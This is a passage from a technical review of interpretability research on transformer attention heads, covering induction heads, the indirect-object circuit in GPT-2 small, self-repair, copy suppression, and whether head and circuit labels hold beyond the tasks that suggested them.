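Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that their own adversarial models give researchers reason to hesitate before treating it as the only faithful one. That conclusion has held up well because it allows for two networks reaching the same answers with different attention. Neither side examined why a network gave a word the weight it did.

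### Why a head attends where it does

In a transformer, the score behind each attention weight comes from multiplying the stream at two positions by the QK circuit. If a sparse autoencoder can rewrite the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. Kamath and colleagues use this to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

```
score = sum over i and j of  a_i × b_j × (f_i · W_QK g_j)

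a_i, f_i = strength and direction of feature i where the head attends from
b_j, g_j = strength and direction of feature j where it attends to
W_QK     = the head's QK circuit
```

Other terms account for the biases and the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Researchers can then list the largest terms and read the labels of the features in them.

Kamath and colleagues also measure how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer. They multiply the strengths of the two features, the head's attention weight between their positions, and how strongly its OV circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one. This measure avoids the mistake in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because a head with a large attention weight still scores low if it moves almost nothing relevant.

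The method revealed an unexpected mechanism when the model was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. There was no clear evidence that the model first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with "yellow". Instead, features on the word "banana" activated a later feature for plausible properties of things, whereas when the question said "red", broadly similar features on "banana" activated a feature for statements that clash. An account of which features influenced which could not explain this difference.

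The difference was in which heads carried the information. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Features for "yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while those for "red" and "banana" do the reverse. On the "yellow" prompt, the researchers weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The heads' attention shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

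This explains each token's score, but the softmax makes its weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens too. A token with a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.98 if the only other token scores 0, and 0.5 if the other token also scores 4. The terms that make up its own score are the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every token, but they have no automatic way to find which other tokens matter. On some prompts, they also can't trace an important feature to its source because part of the residual stream is unexplained.

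### Induction heads, literal and fuzzy

The induction head is the best case for treating heads as units. Suppose a text reads "Aunt Sally laughed. Aunt" and the model predicts "Sally". The simplest account has three steps:

1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and writes into the stream that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Sally".
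3. Its OV circuit moves "Sally" to the current position and raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

The first step is necessary because the token "Sally" does not itself indicate that it followed "Aunt". An induction head therefore depends on a head in an earlier layer, so it cannot exist in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues fully described. Induction heads are also hard to summarise by the kinds of token they attend to. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) separates heads whose average attention depends only on which tokens are present from heads that respond to the particular context. Induction heads clearly belong to the second group, because where they attend depends on a repeated pattern in the text.

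Induction heads also recur, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as universal in their QK and OV circuits as well as their attention patterns. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers searched for the circuit behind a copying task separately on inputs from different frequency bands. In the language model Pythia-1b, all the circuits shared every induction head, and in the smaller Pythia-410m they shared seven of the eight. The induction label therefore does not depend on how common the copied material is.

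The three-step account is too simple for a large model, as it was for the two-layer model in Redwood Research's experiments. Kamath and colleagues traced a similar prompt about Aunt Sally in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At "Sally", the earlier heads matched features for a first name with features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads seem to use content as well as position, although the analysis left out position. At the second "Aunt", the induction heads somewhat favored any name, and favored the name of an aunt or uncle more strongly.

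With "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads made two matches. "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name matched its counterpart. Features from one match hardly interacted with features from the other, so these heads combine at least two separate matches in one score.

To check the explanation of why the model predicts "Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys but nowhere else. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. But they had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that if some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it. Ablating one induction head could therefore have little effect even if its label is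 accurate.

Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in the early layers of the same model often copy literally, while those in middle layers accept looser matches. Some match a word with its translation or opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Their most detailed example is a head that responds to rhyme. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before.

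The most important feature on the query side represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the most important one on the key side represents a line break after an "ee" sound. A literal induction head has the same arrangement, with a token in place of the sound. The main features in the OV circuit are the same as in literal copying. One represents a line break at the attended position, and the other makes the model predict a line break. The head therefore differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit, which matches sounds instead of tokens.

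This evidence comes from attributions. A stronger test would be to weaken the rhyme feature and see whether the attention disappears. If the account is right, "induction head" is a good label for a family of heads, provided that it describes only the form of the computation. To predict when a particular head will copy, we also need to know what counts as a match for that head.

### When one job is spread over several heads

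An attention head may not be a unit of computation if it does several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues found one early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends within four-digit years, within long words and between line breaks. Such a head is polysemantic, but this does not imply superposition. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write many different vectors, so if it writes information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues suggest splitting such a head into three heads that each do one job, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

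*Attention superposition* is the opposite problem, in which one job is spread over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in preliminary work, *Progress on Attention* (2025), using a *multi-token transcoder*. This network computes features at each position, moves them to other positions and predicts the attention layer's output there. Each feature is moved using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. They trained versions with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer transformer.

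Jermyn and colleagues also trained versions in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, these versions needed two to four times as many active features. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues said these results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined value vectors of layers 4 and 10, the two layers with the clearest induction heads. At equal error, its L0 was about half the combined L0 of two autoencoders trained on one layer each. They took this as significant evidence that some representations extend across layers.

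Both results count against the view that each head has one job, but superposition is not the only possible explanation. A transcoder that can mix heads is more flexible, so it should do better even if every head were easy to understand alone. For example, if two heads make the same kind of match, one mixed feature can replace two separate ones. The comparison of layers has a similar possible explanation. If both layers moved exactly the same properties, separate dictionaries would need two active features where a joint dictionary needs one, so the joint dictionary would have half the L0. Layers chosen for their induction heads may overlap more than most.

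Luger and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Progress on Attention*, wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed an example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that we can interpret only by looking at several heads together. Heads that are each understandable alone but do something complicated together would not count.

In one toy model, two attention heads determine the answer together. Each input contains two important numbers from 1 to 4, and each unordered pair has its own correct answer. The first head attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second head uses the reverse order. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3, which rules out a 2, so it supports the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it supports the answers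 for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads.

The researchers who built the model first described this as superposition. A critic replied that a model can spread an algorithm over several components without superposition, and that this task has a simpler solution. One of the researchers later agreed that a single head with at least four dimensions could solve it, and that distributed computation and interference were not enough for true superposition. The example still shows that a head's output can depend on tokens to which it gives almost no weight, because attending to a 3 means that there is no 2.

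### The same computation, divided differently

In a language model, a head that looks meaningless may be polysemantic, part of a larger group, or simply not understood yet. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes experiments that avoid this uncertainty. The researchers trained transformers on artificial sequences produced by several independent hidden processes, so they could calculate how an ideal predictor should update its estimate of each process.

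Transformers represent such processes separately in the residual stream. The experiments in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) included sequences from a chain of five processes that influence one another. During training, the model's representations of these processes moved into orthogonal subspaces. In the ICML experiments, some heads specialised in one process, some combined with others to handle one, and some contributed to several, so separate processes do not necessarily get separate heads.

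The reason is that correct predictions fix only the total that the heads write into each subspace. Suppose two processes, A and B, each need a weighted average of their values at two earlier positions. A needs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and B needs 0.3 and 0.7. These two networks both provide them:

| | Head 1's attention | Head 1 moves | Head 2's attention | Head 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.7, 0.3 | all of A | 0.3, 0.7 | all of B |
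| Shared | 0.9, 0.1 | ¾ of A, ¼ of B | 0.1, 0.9 | ¼ of A, ¾ of B |

In the shared network, A's total weight on the first position is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the other totals are also correct. But neither head's pattern matches the one either process requires. The ICML paper introduces *effective subspace attention*, which measures the heads' joint contribution to each subspace by combining their attention patterns with what their OV circuits move. In this example, it gives A weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in both networks.

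The arrangement that emerged in the experiments depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The results show that a set of heads can carry out a precise computation while every head looks uninterpretable, even when the representations are cleanly separated. They do not show how often language models share work in this way.

If the way a model divides computation among its heads is partly arbitrary, retraining it from a different random starting point might change that division. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models. They trained each two-, four- and eight-layer variant 50 times and each 12-layer variant five times. They then matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts. They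 scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

In an eight-layer model, the average stability score was about 1.0 for heads in the first layer but only about 0.70 for those in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were usually the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. Letting heads match those in other layers raised the scores only slightly. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

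Replacing Adam, a standard training algorithm, with AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable but hardly changed the quality of the models' predictions. So a training setting that barely affects what a model can do can determine whether another laboratory would find the same heads.

The scores compare only attention patterns, so two heads with a perfect match may move different information. Early heads also resemble their neighbours in the same layer more than middle heads do, which makes good matches for them easier to find. A description of a head in one model can be accurate even if the head is unstable across training runs, but someone who studies a middle-layer head cannot assume that the next run will produce a similar one.

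Bali and colleagues found the residual stream much more stable than the heads. They measured similarity differently for the two, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a more stable residual stream is consistent with the ICML results. Training seems to constrain the heads' combined output more tightly than how that output is split among them.

### Units within heads and across them

Some researchers have looked for better units inside heads. A mathematical method called singular value decomposition splits the QK circuit into pieces, so that the score becomes:

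```
score = sum over k of  s_k × (u_k · x_query) × (v_k · x_key)
```

Each piece pairs a direction u_k at the position the head attends from with a direction v_k at the position it attends to, and s_k sets the piece's strength. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 pieces. Researchers had described *name movers* as heads that copy the right name to the end of a sentence, as in the task about Ann, Bob and the drink. *Beyond Components* reports that such heads contain several overlapping functions, aligned with different singular directions. Some of the directions remain hard to interpret.

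Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use singular directions to replace what they call an ever-growing dictionary of named heads. In their account, information passes between two tokens only if they activate a matching pair of directions in the QK circuit and a direction that the OV circuit reads. They treat the directions as features and label them automatically. This also lets them place heads in a continuous space by similarity instead of sorting them into separate types.

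Singular directions must all be at right angles to one another, which is a drawback if they are used as units. For example, three features that share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, cannot each have their own singular direction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that heads may respond to more properties than they have dimensions, in which case each property would correspond to a combination of a few singular directions. Every matrix has an exact singular value decomposition, so its existence is no evidence that the pieces have separate functions.

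In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead look for units that can extend across heads. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces called *subcomponents*, which they train to add up to nearly the whole matrix. On any given input, only a few subcomponents should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the output. The training procedure searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. This is a stricter test than removing subcomponents at random, and it is meant to make them match the network's own steps.

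Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One head in its second attention layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it would usually be called a previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. They traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with substantial weight in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

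Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the previous-token behaviour is distributed across heads. But removing a subcomponent removes it from every head at once, so the experiment would give the same result if each head had its own previous-token mechanism and all read the same direction in the residual stream. The case for a joint mechanism therefore also depends on whether the heads do different parts of the task. The heads seem to read largely different information from the recent tokens, so together they could move more than one head could alone, though Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

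Another behaviour in the same layer fits the older approach better. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key subcomponent for the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", though they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This interaction is strongest in one head, weak in a second and almost absent from the rest, so someone who studied only the main head would have found most of it.

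Even a correct unit could be hard to understand. Each transcoder feature for an MLP writes in one direction, but Luger and colleagues suspect that some units of attention need many dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each match one query direction with one key direction. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. The team never matched the patterns closely with a reasonably small number of active features. They suspected that this was impossible and began to try features with more dimensions.

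## Do labels for heads and circuits hold outside the task that suggested them?

Researchers usually study a head on one task before labeling it. They write many prompts of one kind, find the heads that affect the answers, and describe what each head does on those prompts. The model uses the same heads on all other text, so a label that is accurate for those prompts can be misleading elsewhere.

### The circuit for indirect objects

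Much of the evidence comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, does this. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. On average the right name scored 3.56 higher than the other, and a lead of that size makes a name about 35 times as probable.

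Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Three groups of heads do most of this work:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the last token, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the queries of the next group.
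3. *Name mover heads*, also at the last token, then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy the name they attend to.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes to the component they were studying. Their final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the other classes, previous-token heads and induction heads, provide a second way to detect the repeated name. *Negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers did not expect to find the last class, *backup name movers*.

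Some of these labels held when tested on other text. On random tokens, the duplicate token heads still attended to earlier copies of the current token, and the induction heads still continued repeated sequences. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", a role that cannot be deduced from the label "induction head", even though the label is correct.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the circuit for the same task using sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. It found features that matched the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads. This makes it less likely that the labels are artefacts of studying whole heads.

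### Heads that take over after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy it. They labelled the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two favour "John". For the last four, the label describes what they do after the ablation, so it would mislead someone studying the intact model.

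Researchers call such compensation *self-repair*, and it makes ablation results hard to interpret. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's lead. If ablating the head lowers the lead by only 0.2, later components made up about 0.3, and the head looks less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation when models recall facts, so self-repair is not limited to tasks involving names.

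### Does the circuit fail where the model fails?

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. When they ablated every head outside it, the right name kept 87% of its lead. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the combinations that would make the two differ most, they found some for which the leads differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit therefore leaves out components that matter, at least when others are missing.

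These tests all used the original kind of prompt. If the model discards repeated names, as the proposed algorithm does, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

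*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the circuit alone on prompts of this kind, and the circuit's accuracy stayed nearly perfect while the full model's fell to about 89%. A faithful description of a model should reproduce its mistakes. The algorithm correctly predicts that the model will make more errors on these prompts, but the heads that supposedly carry it out make almost none, so components outside the circuit must contribute to the model's errors.

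*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the indirect-object circuit's worst failures by comparing its output with the full model's in a million runs. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. For a circuit that predicts which year could end a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", the figures were 2.09 and 5.31. Many of the worst cases for indirect objects involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts.

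Their test was stricter than the original in two ways. They replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from sentences about other objects and places, while earlier tests had changed only the names. They also compared the probabilities of every possible next word, although the circuit was meant to explain only the choice between two names. The large divergences show that the circuit omits much of what determines the model's predictions, but they are weaker evidence about how well it explains that choice.

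The heads inside the circuit may also work in more than one way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups that depended on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different groups, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. On prompts in four languages, the models reused many heads, but the signals were often specific to one language. "Name mover" may therefore accurately describe what a head outputs on all these prompts without explaining how the head picks the name.

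### A better label for a head that opposes the answer

Negative name movers only push against the right answer on this task, so it is odd that a model has them. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them on a large collection of ordinary web pages and found a useful function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about the store, the repeated word that earlier heads predict is the right answer, so suppressing it makes the model's prediction worse.

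McDougall and colleagues tested this label by deleting all of the head's output except what the label describes. They kept output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those, only the part that lowered that same token's score. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The head's weights also support the label. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. The label still doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

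Copy suppression explains 39% of the self-repair on this task. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. Wang and colleagues had guessed that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, which suggests that dropout is not the whole explanation.

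### Three heads on ordinary text

Copy suppression is a favorable case because one short rule describes most of what the head does. Luger and colleagues studied three heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text and got more mixed results.

An earlier study of how the model decides where to break lines identified a *line width* head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the length of the line. The same head also attends within words and years that the tokenizer splits in two, from the second piece to the first. For example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of these three behaviours, which together account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined.

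Even so, their description of the head's behaviour on years was slightly too broad. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and both the attention patterns and the features involved suggested that the head handles all of them. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, which someone who had only read examples would have been very unlikely to find.

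The *answer selection* head was named in a study of multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most contain one. In dialogues and classification tasks, as in multiple-choice questions, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies that content when the model is about to mention it. Different kinds of text involve different features. These features are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map several of them close together. This suggests that the head does a single, more general job.

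Luger and colleagues lean towards this view. They could check a precise description against every example and notice the exceptions, but "relevant content" is so vague that almost any example could seem to fit.

The third head attends between places and people, and Luger and colleagues could not tell why from ordinary text. They therefore generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. The head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time. They call this *same-set suppression*.

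In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction. But the head's QK circuit turns the country into a query and those cities into keys that point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of −0.47. For cities in other countries, the average cosine between query and key is about zero, so these cities get higher attention scores.

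The rule works less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's examples have nothing to do with places, and others connect places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity.

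When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. Because this is still far below 0.87, something besides the mismatch between countries must have contributed to the original attention.

### Circuits that are not specific to their task

A label for a group of components, or circuit, can also be accurate without being informative. If removing "the circuit for addition" also ruins a model's answers about science, the name is misleading. Li and Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a question about colours mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

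For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used an automatic method to find the 10% of components that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
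| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks are consistent across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but most of the neurons that matter for one example do not matter for the next. A second automatic method gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons. In one model, Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like the neuron circuits.

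The result for heads and blocks mostly reflects the blocks. MLP blocks made up over 90% of each circuit in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. An MLP block is a large part of a layer, so it is unsurprising that every task needs several. One of the three shared heads puts most of its attention on the first token. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. The softmax forces a head's attention to add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful.

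The findings still weaken the common argument that two tasks share an algorithm if their circuits share many heads. An earlier study had drawn this conclusion after finding that GPT-2 medium uses 78% of the same heads for a task about indirect objects and one about coloured objects. Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions, so overlap alone cannot support that conclusion. The two automatic methods also gave different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. One method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average.

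### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms, using a copying task on words of different frequency. Each prompt shows five words, a target and ten other words, then repeats the first five, and the model must produce the target. The researchers used four ranges of word frequency and a mixture, and searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit was a set of connections between heads and MLP blocks.

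In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits for rare and common words came from the search that found them. Circuits from different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.366, and circuits from repeated searches within one range had an overlap of only 0.385. The search removes connections one by one, and when two routes have the same effect, a tiny difference in the data can determine which one it removes.

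The researchers then tested what the differences did. Connections found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, depending on the model. Those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Adding the connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as it did on that range. The researchers call such misleading differences *phantom specialization*.

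To check whether the same tests could find real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. The tests did detect that these models used different components for the two rules.

The researchers also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections shared by all five conditions, this looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

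The study compared connections between whole components, so a single head could still use different features for rare and common words. Franco and colleagues found that heads used different features for different prompts about indirect objects. But those prompts differed in structure, which is more likely than word frequency to change how a model computes the answer.

### What the unnamed heads contribute

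Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested whether the heads left off a list of named heads matter for a broader ability, in-context learning. They gave models up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant descriptions and "bar" after complaints, and asked for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, about twenty *writer* heads add each sentence's class to the residual stream at its label. About ninety *reader* heads then attend from the end of the new sentence to labels that followed sentences of the same class, and copy them. About two dozen *brake* heads make whichever label came last less likely.

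Several of these roles resemble older ones. The readers are induction heads that match classes instead of tokens, and the brakes resemble negative name movers. Duplicate token heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, and this signal moves the readers' attention from the attention sink to the labels. Ablating these heads shifted the signal as predicted in all three models that Gao and Gao studied, but they could confirm the expected effect on the answers only in Qwen, because the heads also carry other information. A head's label can therefore correctly describe what the head detects without reliably predicting the effect of removing it.

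No single reader is necessary. In Qwen, ablating the most important reader lowered the right label's lead by 0.09, while ablating twenty together lowered it by 0.74. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads tested one at a time changed the lead by more than 0.12, but ablating 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90. A study that removed heads only one at a time would probably have left all of these brakes unlabeled.

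Gao and Gao's first explanation for the large groups, the limited strength of each head, is only part of the reason. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 to the lead, so a lead of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. But if this were the whole reason, amplifying a few readers could make up for removing the rest. When Gao and Gao ablated seventeen of twenty readers and quadrupled the output of the other three, they recovered only part of the loss, so the ablated readers must carry information that the other three lack.

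To measure what the named heads leave out, Gao and Gao kept 79 of them working at the last position and replaced every other head's output there with its output on a similar prompt. This preserved about 60% of the right label's lead, while keeping a similar number of random heads preserved little or none. When the replacements were average outputs from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. The same list of heads can therefore look adequate or useless depending on what replaces the other heads' outputs.

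Some of the unnamed heads mattered because they worked against the answer. Replacing only the unnamed heads in the last eight layers raised the lead, so their net effect had been to lower it. Others mattered only on different prompts. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", the named heads preserved only about a quarter of the lead that came from the examples. Further searches found 110 more heads, which attend in the same way when the labels are invented but barely affect the answer there. Gao and Gao had predicted that they would find at most ten more heads in the last eight layers, but they found 37.

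With all 189 heads, the circuit preserved nearly all of that part of the lead on meaningful labels. On invented labels, its lead was more than twice the intact model's. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It seems to contain what is needed in those layers to find the right label, but it is not a faithful copy of the model, whose unnamed heads reduce its confidence. The test replaced heads only at the last position, so the earlier steps, in which the writers prepare the labels, ran in the intact model.

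### Programs in place of labels

One way to fix vague or narrow labels is to write them as computer programs. A program must give a definite prediction for any text, so researchers can test it far from the examples that suggested it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a program for every head in four models. They showed it a summary of the head's attention on simple children's stories and asked for a short Python function that takes a sentence and returns the predicted attention pattern. The language model then revised the function once, after seeing where the function's predictions were best and worst. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 to produce.

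They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention on new stories:

```
overlap = (sum of the smaller of the two weights for each pair of tokens)
          / (sum of the larger of the two weights for each pair of tokens)
```

Hayes and colleagues scored each head by whichever program in the collection fit it best. They report average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, though their appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. The programs fit much worse for BERT, an older model whose heads can also attend to later words.

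A simple program can get such a score. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and two others 0.1 each, a program that always gives the first token all the attention has an overlap of 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of the heads. The best program for a head was almost never the one written for it. In TinyLlama this was true of 99.9% of heads, and their own programs had an average overlap of only 28%. The collection captures the patterns many heads share better than the differences between them.

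Hayes and colleagues also replaced the attention patterns of real heads with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads that fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Using programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program matters.

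Deleting the same heads is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads they replaced first are mostly attention sinks, which the model hardly needs.

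Their claim about question answering has the same problem. They could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss on six sets of questions, and concluded that the programs capture almost everything those heads do. But deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. On these questions, the only evidence that the programs do anything useful comes from replacements beyond those points in those two models.

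The programs also replace only a head's attention pattern and keep its original OV circuit. Deleting the head removes both, so part of the programs' advantage over deletion may come from the OV circuits. Comparing the programs with one fixed pattern, such as full attention to the first token, would show how much the details of each program add.

Still, if a program for the line width head linked "1" to any three digits after it, the program would make a definite prediction for 1990, and running it on every year would expose the mistake. The same-set suppression head would be harder to capture in a program, because its attention to the word "a" depended on what an earlier head had written there. A program that reads only the text would have to determine from the text that the passage was about Zambia.

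## Do feature descriptions say what the network represents?

A program that imitates an attention head makes a prediction for every text, but most labels for neurons and features are only a few words long, and people usually write them after reading the texts that activate the neuron or feature most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly this way of labeling can go wrong. They ran sentences through BERT, took the final-layer vector for each whole sentence, and looked at the ten sentences with the highest value in one coordinate.

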